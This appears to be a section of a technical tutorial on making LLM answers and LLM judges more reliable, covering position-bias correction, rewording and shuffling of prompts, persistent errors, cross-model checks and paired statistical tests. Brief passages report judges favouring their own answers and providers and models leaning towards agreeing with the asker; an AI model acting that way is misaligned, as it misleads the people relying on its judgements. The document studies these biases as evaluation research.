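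A grading scale is also a list of options, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias there too. Its remedy is to list the scores in different orders in the grading instructions and average the resulting grades, similar to averaging scores over paraphrases.

### Estimating the bias on a few questions

Rotating every question multiplies the cost by four. PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, rotates only a small sample:

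1. Choose about 5% of the questions at random and ask each in all four rotations, recording the probability of every letter.
2. For each of these questions, average the log probability of each letter over the rotations. Every option has stood behind every letter, so the content cancels and the letter preference remains.
3. Convert these averages back to probabilities and average them over the sampled questions. The result is the letter prior.
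4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting the bias on the log scale. In symbols, with $n$ rotations,

$$P_{\text{prior}}(L) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\ln P_r(L)\right), \qquad P_{\text{corrected}}(L) \propto \frac{P(L)}{P_{\text{prior}}(L)}$$

Suppose the prior is 40% for A and 20% for each other letter, and on a new question the model gives 45% to A, 35% to B and 10% each to C and D. Dividing these probabilities by the prior gives 1.125, 1.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B. None of this requires knowing the right answer. For 1,000 questions, PriDe needs four calls for each of 50 questions and one for each of the other 950, or 1,150 in total, compared with 4,000 for full rotation.

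PriDe needs the letter probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. Zheng and colleagues got around this for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers per prompt, which removes most of the savings. PriDe also assumes the preference is about the same on all questions, so the team should estimate it again when the subject changes.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) compared PriDe with a two-call method on 41 versions of open models. The two-call method asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities of each option. Reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones.

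| Method | Accuracy gap between letters (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe stopped some answers from changing with the order of the options but made others start, so the number of order-dependent questions hardly changed. Reversal removed about a third of the flips, but more of those questions ended up with a consistent wrong answer than the gain in accuracy would suggest. A team that uses disagreement between orders as a warning should therefore save the separate answers before combining them.

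### Combining rankings of shuffled lists

When a model ranks a whole list, such as ten passages by their relevance to a question, it may overlook items in the middle. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced permutation self-consistency for this case. The program shuffles the list several times, has the model rank each version, and looks for the ranking that is closest overall to the results. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite order (the Kendall tau distance).

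Suppose three shuffles of passages X, Y and Z produce the rankings YZX, ZYX and YXZ. The central ranking is YZX because it has the smallest total distance from all three. It matches the first and differs from each of the others in the order of one pair, for a total distance of 2.

Tang and colleagues used 20 shuffles. When models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, the correlation with the true order rose from 0.35 to 0.53 for Mistral-7B and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the improvement. Raising the temperature had little effect, which suggests that shuffling produced most of the gain. Even among these 2023 models, the stronger ones gained less.

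### Preferences that move with the answer

Swapping the answers and averaging the results cancels only bias that depends on position. If a judge prefers longer answers, the longer answer has that advantage in both positions. This preference is part of $q$ in the equations above, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

Such preferences can be far larger than position bias. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with formatting such as headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even after averaging over both positions. When the two answers were identical, the preference for a position was at most 0.04. Padding an answer to nearly three times its length helped it with Llama-3.3-70B (+0.44) and hurt it slightly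 with Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12).

Judges may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and presentation order did not explain the difference.

Han and Kim's results show that balance is a poor guide to a judge's preferences. They ranked nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts after swapping the order of the answers, and compared each ranking with one based on users' votes on the same answers.

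| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Rank correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 0.17 |

The most consistent judge was not the one that agreed most with users. A low correlation with users doesn't prove that a judge is wrong, because users have their own tastes, but swapping the order of answers clearly did not make the judges interchangeable. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite also favoured systems from their own providers more than users did.

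Before judging, a team can remove some of these advantages by converting both answers to plain text, setting a common length limit, and choosing a judge from a company whose models wrote neither answer.

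## Wrong answers that survive rewording

A model that has learned a mistake well will repeat it under every wording, so agreement between variants shows that an answer is stable but not that it is true. Similarly, swapping the order of two answers doesn't remove a judge's bias toward longer ones. In the team's invented figures, 50 of the 200 wrong answers went undetected at every threshold because they stayed the same across wordings. The real number of such errors limits what checking and voting can achieve.

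### Sixteen models under shuffled and reworded prompts

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) is the broadest attempt to separate stable errors from unstable ones. The researchers tested 16 open models from six families on eight multiple-choice or true-or-false benchmarks, with 10 to 50 variants of each prompt. They counted the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer, so the results did not depend on random sampling.

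They use two measures. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two variants produce different answers, the same quantity as the share of questions with conflicting answers in the earlier example. Self-consistency, which here has nothing to do with voting, is the chance that two randomly drawn variants of one question produce the same answer. If $p_a$ is the share of variants that produce answer $a$, it is

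$$SC = \sum_a p_a^2$$

Ganesh and colleagues call a question stable if it scores 0.8 or more. With 20 variants, a split of 18 to 2 scores 0.82 and a split of 17 to 3 scores 0.75, so roughly nine variants in ten must agree. They class each stable question as either a reliable success or a persistent error, and count all other questions as "randomness", even those the model happens to get right under the original prompt.

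The table gives results for two of the models. Med-HALT consists of medical exam questions, and in Wiki-FACTOR the model must identify the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage. The last column is calculated here from the paper's figures. The share of questions that are both ambiguous and answered wrongly can't exceed the ambiguity, so the share of all questions that get the same wrong answer under every variant is at least the error rate minus the ambiguity.

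| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, with standard deviation (%) | Ambiguity (%) | Same wrong answer throughout, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8 ± 0.4 | 60.5 | 4.6 |
| Med-HALT, Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6 ± 0.2 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0 ± 1.0 | 21.8 | 45.2 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3 ± 0.8 | 17.1 | 43.5 |
| Wiki-FACTOR, Llama2-13B-Chat | 50.3 ± 1.1 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
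| Wiki-FACTOR, Llama3-8B-Instruct | 48.4 ± 1.2 | 42.3 | 9.3 |

On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy hardly varied, but its answer changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate, but more than half of its errors were identical under all 20 prompt variants. On TruthfulQA, at least two thirds of each model's errors persisted across the variants. This fits the benchmark's purpose of testing popular misconceptions.

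These figures depend on what the researchers varied. Of the three benchmarks in the table, only Wiki-FACTOR had paraphrased prompts. On Med-HALT they only shuffled the answer options, and the 60.5% includes questions on which just one of 20 orders changed the answer. On TruthfulQA they only reordered six worked examples placed before the question. This is a mild change, so some of the errors that survived it would probably not survive a paraphrase. The paraphrases that Faghih and colleagues wrote for TruthfulQA did produce right answers that the original wording had not.

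Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether error detectors track correctness or stability. They took four scores, including the model's own uncertainty and its reply when asked whether its answer was correct. For each of the 16 models, they averaged each score separately for right and wrong answers and tested whether the two averages differed systematically across models. They then did the same for stable and unstable answers. With four scores on three benchmarks, there were 12 tests of each kind. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, no score differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

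The paper's summary, that detectors find consistency and not correctness, is a little too strong because half of the correctness tests succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that comparing averages reveals little about how well a score sorts individual answers. They name three further limits: the benchmarks contain no free-form answers, the detectors are simple baselines, and nobody checked that the automatic paraphrases kept the meaning. The models are also old; the newest is Llama 3, from 2024.

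### How many errors are stable

Newer models make fewer errors, but a large share of the remaining errors persist when the question is reworded. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions. They varied each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text, with three variants of each kind. An answer passed their check if its consistency across the original and the three variants was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

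| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Failed the check | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The check was useful because it cut the error rate by a third, and one in three of the answers it flagged was wrong. But 60% of all errors passed. Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the wrong answers that passed were identical under every variant of the prompt. The true share may be higher, because raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1, which should admit only identical answers, removed hardly any of these errors. On questions that required a calculation from financial tables, 83% of the errors passed.

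Agreement was an even weaker guide to correctness on GPQA, the set of very hard science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), each student wrote a prompt and used it to ask the same question 50 times. In 77% of the sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. For 28% of the questions, every student who asked GPT-4.1 got a wrong majority answer with at least that much agreement, although on average only two or three students asked each question.

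Some of these errors were less persistent than they looked. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content in all three orders on only 56% of them. An error that survives paraphrasing may disappear when the options are reordered, so a team with multiple-choice questions should do both. Some apparent errors may also be faults in the answer key, and Ding found such faults on a minority of questions. These faults matter more for strong models, because a model that consistently gives the right answer will be marked wrong every time if the key is wrong.

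Stable errors, unlike unstable ones, don't seem to become rarer as models get larger. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. They compared nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion weights on science and trivia questions. Unstable errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Cicek and colleagues found the same pattern across two versions of ChatGPT. Neither study reworded its questions, so some of these errors might disappear if the questions were paraphrased.

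Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread over different meanings, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on unstable errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This failure follows almost by definition, because an error on which all samples agree has the lowest possible entropy and so can't score as more uncertain than a right answer. Asking the model whether its answer was true still worked to some extent on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75.

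How common such errors are depends on the task. Pawar and colleagues found that all sampled answers fell into one meaning group for 39% of the wrong answers on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on financial summaries. The coarse grouping mentioned earlier probably inflated the 99% figure. Agreement can still help detect wrong answers. In Wu and colleagues' tests over 16 models, the AUROC of agreement between paraphrases ranged from 0.55 on school statistics to 0.84 on arithmetic.

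### How much a second model helps

A second model can expose a persistent error if it doesn't make the same error. Estimates of how often models share errors vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent errors of Llama-3.1-70B, partly because the Llama model was five times larger and got many of the questions right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had chosen randomly among three wrong options.

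The less encouraging estimates are more relevant to users of strong models, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the financial test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, and both were consistent on 159 of these. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on about 45. Hard questions and mistakes in the answer key would produce some of this overlap even between unrelated models.

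In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured the correlation between errors. It was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula for correlated votes, four repeated answers count as about 1.3 independent answers, and answers from four models of different families count as about 1.7. This difference is modest but can still matter. On 30 competition problems, a vote of four models solved 70%, while a vote over 32 answers from one model solved 43%.

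The same study shows where a panel fails. The table lists the share of questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer, and the accuracy of their unanimous answers.

| Benchmark | Unanimous and wrong | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Wrong answers to mathematics problems mostly differ from one another, so four matching answers are strong evidence that the answer is correct. On GPQA, Liu traced the wrong answers that models shared to conventions that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one.

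Voting also helps little when one model is much stronger than the rest. Liu notes that a panel whose members differ greatly in strength does not beat its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access and found that their accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A team that knows which model is strongest should therefore use that model and treat the others' objections as reasons to check its answer, instead of letting them outvote it. On legal questions, the team should also check answers against the law, because no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when answering in its own words.

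The second model doesn't have to answer the question at all. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), it reads the first model's answer, and a program computes how improbable it finds the text. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to prompt $x$, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

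where $p_v$ is the second model's probability. If it gives every token a probability of 0.5, the score is 2, and if it gives every token 0.05, the score is 20. On MMLU, this had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions with a passage of text, the first model's own probabilities often did better. Gorbett and Jana tested only models of up to 8 billion weights. The method suits a fixed commercial model because only the second model has to reveal its probabilities.

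A team with labelled answers can also train a small classifier on the second model's hidden states as it processes each answer. Tan and colleagues did this to detect Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. A classifier that used only Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one that used Qwen's own.

### Where persistent errors come from

**False beliefs in the training data.** A model learns popular mistakes along with facts. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks when asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The benchmark's answer is Claudette Colvin, who did so nine months earlier but is much less famous. Loose associations can have the same effect. The model gave fighting infection as magnesium's role in the oral polio vaccine, where it is actually a stabiliser.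 After searching the web, Ganesh and colleagues guessed that the model had linked magnesium supplements with immunity.

**Outdated facts.** A model's training data end at some date. If a minister has resigned since then, every paraphrase of "Who is the minister?" will tend to return the old name. That name was once the right answer, so it may appear thousands of times in the training data, and the model may give it a very high probability.

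One Med-HALT question asked for a diagnosis based on a picture of a rash, but the benchmark did not include the picture. Llama3-8B-Instruct repeatedly chose a common childhood illness instead of the rarer correct one. The choice was sensible without the picture, which no rewording could supply.

**A false premise.** Suppose the team's list includes the question "In what year did Australia's capital move from Sydney to Canberra?" Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, but from Melbourne. The team writes three paraphrases:

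- When did Canberra replace Sydney as the capital of Australia?
- Sydney stopped being Australia's capital in which year?
- In which year did Australia transfer its capital from Sydney to Canberra?

A model may well answer "1927" to all four, and the database would record a move that never happened. Better paraphrases would not help, because a rewording that dropped Sydney would be a different question, and the filters for meaning drift would rightly reject it. The team has to ask about the premise separately, for example "Where did Australia's parliament sit before it moved to Canberra?"

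**A lean towards agreement.** Developers often train chat models on people's ratings of answers. If raters prefer answers that support what they already think, the model can learn to agree. Paraphrases of "Isn't it true that the treaty failed?" all suggest the same answer, so reversing the claim is a better test. If the model also agrees that the treaty succeeded, it is responding to the wording of the question rather than the facts. ChatGPT's bias towards "true" in the test by Cicek and colleagues may have a similar cause, though their study can't establish this.

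Training on ratings may also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Ding suggests, but did not test, that this training concentrates the model's probability on one answer, which would explain why GPT-4.1 so often gave the same answer repeatedly to questions it got wrong.

### Looking up the answer brings back wording sensitivity

A false or outdated answer might be corrected by giving the model a document that contains the fact. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages related to the prompt and puts them before it. Ganesh and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false. Their search program, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the prompt, giving rare words more weight.

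Retrieval made more answers reliably right, but it also turned many persistent errors into unstable ones, because different wordings fetched different documents. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct had consistently answered that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. With retrieval, the model answered correctly, 1989, when a paraphrase fetched a document containing that year, and still answered 1992 when it didn't. The self-consistency of its answers to this question fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

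The table shows how often the ten paraphrases of a prompt fetched at least two different documents, as a range over the models.

| Answers with retrieval | Wiki-FACTOR | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 24–29% | 80–92% |
| Stable and wrong | 42–46% | 85–91% |
| Unstable | 69–75% | 88–95% |

On Wiki-FACTOR, unstable answers were clearly associated with unstable search results. On FEVER, the documents changed for nearly every question, including those that the models answered reliably, so changes in the search results explain much less of the instability there. An answer may stay the same when the documents change because both documents contain the fact, or because the model can answer without either. A search that compares meanings instead of words might vary less, but the study did not include one.

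An error that now changes with the wording is an improvement for a team, because comparing variants can flag it. Better still, the team can run the search with every wording, pool the documents and give the same pool to each variant. Any remaining disagreement then comes from how the model reads the evidence. Saving the documents also helps, because a reviewer can settle most disagreements by looking at them.

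### Matching the remedy to the error

If a model gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question, comparing the answers won't reveal the error. A team therefore can't wait for answers to disagree before it applies the other remedies. It has to choose them in advance, based on the type of question.

| Kind of error | Behaviour under paraphrase | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly held answer or chance slip | Answers differ | More variants, then a flag or a vote |
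| Preference for a letter or position | Often stable | Reordered options |
| False belief or outdated fact | Stable | A current, authoritative source |
| False premise | Stable | A separate question about the premise, checked against a source |
| Lean towards agreement | Stable | A neutral question and its reverse |
| Repeated mistake in arithmetic, logic or code | Often stable | A calculation or a test |
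| Gap peculiar to one model | Stable | A different model, preferably from another company |
| Missing context or a matter of judgement | Stable or not | A person who knows the case |

A calculation or test is the best remedy where one exists, because its result doesn't depend on what any model has learned. But it still needs the right inputs. If a model misreads "closes on Sundays" and writes a program for seven days of sales, the program will reproduce the wrong total.

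Reviews by a second model miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), second-model reviewers found 35% to 58% of factual errors, depending on the reviewer, but only 9% to 31% of errors that depended on the operational context. A reviewer usually can't know, for example, that a firm's financial year starts in April unless it is told.

Methods that work differently also tend to miss different errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared a step-by-step reasoning checker with two judges that assessed each solution as a whole. At least one of the three failed on 15 problems, but all three failed on only two of them. For the team's database, a second kind of check will therefore often be more useful than a sixth wording. The team could look up all current office-holders, recompute every total with a program, and save its reviewers for questions that neither method can settle.

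## Testing whether the procedure helps before relying on it

Every technique for varying the prompt has helped some models on some tasks and done nothing, or done harm, on others. A team can find out whether a procedure works for its own model and questions with a test in six steps:

1. Collect questions like those in use and look up the right answers.
2. Choose the variants and thresholds on one part of these questions, and keep the rest for the test.
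3. Compare the procedure with a single call, with the same number of repeats of one prompt, and with a better single prompt.
4. Count right, wrong and withheld answers separately.
5. Check, question by question, whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Gains that do not carry over

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (Jerge and Evans, 2025) tested several methods on a range of models and benchmarks, and found that methods that substantially improve weaker models often fail to help better ones. According to a summary from their laboratory, UVA Security Research Group's *TMLR*, the six methods were step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote over repeats, three schemes that organise the model's reasoning in other ways, and a debate between copies of the model. Each lowered accuracy on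 at least one benchmark. None of them rewords the question, so the results are a general warning about this kind of method, not a test of prompt perturbation.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested prompt perturbation by changing the layout of prompts. They gave eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks in ten formats each, which differed in capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. The table compares three remedies with a plain prompt that contained two worked examples. The spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format.

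| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Models with a significantly smaller spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template ensemble | Averages each answer's probability over several formats | Lower | 4 of 8 |
| Batch calibration | Subtracts from each answer's log probability its average over a batch of questions | Higher for all 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Light retraining | Trains a small set of added weights on varied formats | Much higher | 1 of 8 |

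Averaging over formats lowered accuracy because a single bad format sometimes pulled the average down. Voting is less affected by one outlier and needs only the answers. Seleznyov and colleagues tested voting across formats with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 point for each.

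The vote therefore protected against an unlucky choice of format but didn't produce many more right answers. The protection also mattered less than it would for a small model. On the same ten tasks, the plain prompt's spread was 16 points for Llama-3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen-2.5 7B.

### Questions like the ones in use

Batch calibration looks like the best choice in that table for anyone who can't retrain the model, but it assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the classes. When the researchers changed the tasks so that one class made up 90% of the examples, it fell below the plain prompt in their ranking. A team that sorts mostly routine messages from a few urgent ones would have chosen the wrong method if it had relied on the results from the balanced tasks.

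The labelled questions should be a random sample of real questions, including ambiguous ones and those with false premises. Whoever looks up the correct answers should not see the model's answer first, since a plausible wrong answer can influence the search. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because the model may have seen their questions in training.

The team then splits the sample by question, so that all variants of a question stay in the same part. It uses one part to pick the variants, the voting rule and the threshold for a flag. It can't use the same questions to measure how well these choices work. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the team tries each on 100 questions. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, by luck. Prompts tested on the same questions make correlated errors, which reduces this overestimate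 but doesn't remove it.

Real improvements can also fail to carry over to new tasks. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested a training method designed to make a model's output probabilities agree across different wordings of a prompt. For two Llama models, it produced the best agreement of any method on validation data. But on tasks that were new to the model, it gave the smaller model the worst agreement of any method that trained on several wordings.

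### Comparing with repeats and with a better prompt

A procedure that makes eight calls has an advantage over a single call even if the prompt never changes. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, measured the gain from repetition alone. Voting over 16 answers to the same prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 70.1% to 80.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 90.1% to 93.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

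Mirzaei used these votes as the baseline for seven methods, in which the model plans before solving, criticises and rewrites its answer, picks the best of its own eight answers, or debates with copies of itself. The test used 150 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The model answered the plain prompt 16 times for every problem, and a program drew at random from these answers to estimate how accurate a vote of any size up to 16 would be. Mirzaei then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens.

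In 36 comparisons across three model sizes, no method did significantly better than repeated sampling with equal compute. Ten comparisons showed significantly worse results, and all ten involved a model judging or rewriting its own work. The clearest case compared two ways of choosing from the same eight answers to each MATH-500 problem. The 3-billion-parameter model chose a correct answer 52.0% of the time, while the most frequent answer was correct 69.3% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference.

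None of the seven methods reworded the question, so the study doesn't show that paraphrases lose to repeats. It also could not reliably detect differences below about five points, and most of the reported gains from rewording are smaller than that. One result depended on how to treat answers that hit the length limit. On the 109 MATH-500 problems for which every method gave a readable answer, the largest model's own choice of answer beat the equal-budget vote by 2.7 points.

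The design is still the right one to copy. If the team asks each test question 16 times in its original wording, it can use those answers to calculate results for two, five or eight repeats and compare each with the results from the same number of prompt variants.

A better single prompt is the simplest alternative, because once written it adds no model calls per question. One added sentence about dates fixed many of the errors that Errica and colleagues found. But Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found with four small open models that the match between a particular wording and a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in performance per example. One wording was rarely the best for all examples, so using variants may still improve on a better prompt.

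### Right, wrong and withheld

To measure a change in accuracy, the team needs to know the accuracy both with and without the procedure. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, inserted extra text after one sentence of a question's background, trying each sentence in turn. In one version, the extra text was a paraphrase of the sentence. This is similar to prompt perturbation, except that the paraphrase appears beside the original wording instead of in a separate prompt. The table gives results in per cent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

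| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 21.2 | 24.4 | 19.9 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 53.6 | 43.6 | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 67.0 | 67.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 73.4 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The smallest model gained 3.2 points, but more than a third of its answers switched between right and wrong. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so randomly changing this model's answers could have produced the same gain.

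To check whether a gain was accidental, the researchers measured how far each insertion moved the model towards or away from the right answer. Let $m$ be the log probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one, and $\Delta$ the change in $m$ after the insertion. They randomly kept or flipped the sign of each $\Delta$, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how many answers would have become right or wrong each time. A method passed if it corrected more answers than the random changes usually did without also breaking more, and the small model's gain did not meet this standard.

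This test is stricter than a team needs. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote explanations of the sentences, Gemma-3 4B's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.0%. The explanations corrected 14.1% of answers and made 4.7% wrong. They also failed the test, because they turned more right answers wrong than random changes would have. Most teams would still welcome the nine-point gain if it held up on new questions.

Withheld answers need a column of their own, since a procedure can avoid errors simply by answering less. Here are invented results for 500 test questions:

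| Procedure | Calls per question | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Better single prompt | 1 | 410 | 90 | 0 |
| Vote over repeats | 5 | 408 | 92 | 0 |
| Vote over variants | 5 | 412 | 88 | 0 |
| Flag after disagreement between repeats | 5 | 316 | 44 | 140 |
| Flag after disagreement between variants | 5 | 320 | 40 | 140 |

The variants look useful compared with the original prompt, because voting across them gives 12 more right answers. Compared with the better prompt, the vote gives two more right answers and takes four extra calls per question. The two flags withhold the same number of answers, so they can be compared directly, and rewording lets through only four fewer errors than repeating.

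Compared with the original prompt, flagging variants loses 80 right answers and avoids 60 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. If a person answers the questions left blank, the team should count that person's time instead of the lost right answers.

### Testing the difference

The comparison should be paired, with both procedures answering the same questions. Only the questions that exactly one of them gets right then matter. Suppose the vote over variants corrected 30 of the original prompt's wrong answers and turned 18 right answers wrong, which gives the net gain of 12. If the two procedures were equally good, each of these 48 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time. The gain is 2.4 percentage points, with a 95%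 interval from about −0.3 to 5.1, so the team can't yet rule out that the vote has no effect on accuracy.

The number of questions needed follows from the same reasoning. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one procedure is right, and $\delta$ the true difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the team needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2 (d - \delta^2)$$

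questions. Suppose voting corrects 40 answers per 1,000 and breaks 15, as in the team's original example. Then $d = 0.055$ and $\delta = 0.025$, and the test needs about 700 labelled questions. For a database of 1,000 entries, finding that many answers by hand would be most of the job, so the test makes sense only if the team will go on to use the procedure on many more questions.

Testing several procedures makes it more likely that one will appear to help by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by requiring the smallest of $k$ p-values to be below $0.05/k$, the next below $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on until one fails. Mirzaei got the ten significant results by applying the correction separately to each combination of model and benchmark. Only two remained significant when it was applied to all 36 comparisons together.

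### Why eight answers are not eight observations

It is tempting to get a larger sample by counting every answer. With 500 questions and eight variants, the team has 4,000 answers, but it does not have 4,000 independent observations. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, explain the problem for generative surveys, in which a language model plays many customers and says whether each would buy a product. They write the chance that customer $i$ says yes to paraphrase $j$ as $p_{ij}$, with

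$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the customer's general readiness to buy, $u_j$ is the effect of the wording on all customers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is an effect specific to this combination of customer and wording. For the team, $i$ would be a question, $j$ a wording of the shared instruction, and "yes" a correct answer.

All answers to one question share $p_i$. If the model hasn't learned who designed a bridge, it will tend to fail under all eight wordings, so the eight failures amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Likewise, all answers under one wording share $u_j$, so a badly phrased instruction can lower the results on hundreds of questions.

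Helm and Priebe showed that a standard test can find false differences far too often when it doesn't account for shared wording. They divided 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers into two groups and compared the groups as if they described different products. A sound test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. With ten simulated customers, five paraphrases per group and five repeats of each, the ordinary sign test found one 18% of the time for Ministral 3B. With 50 customers, the rate rose to 54% because the test counted the customers' common reaction to the wording as independent evidence.

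Their remedy treats each wording as one observation:

1. For each pair of wordings, one from each group, average the difference in results over all customers.
2. Average these differences over the pairs.
3. Reverse the sign of each pair's difference at random, and average again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

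For Ministral 3B with 50 customers, this test raised a false alarm 6% of the time instead of 54%.

The right test depends on what the team wants to conclude. If it will use exactly the wordings it tested, only the questions are a sample, and the paired test by question is enough. If it wants to know whether one style of instruction generally beats another, the wordings are a sample too, and it should use the test by wording.

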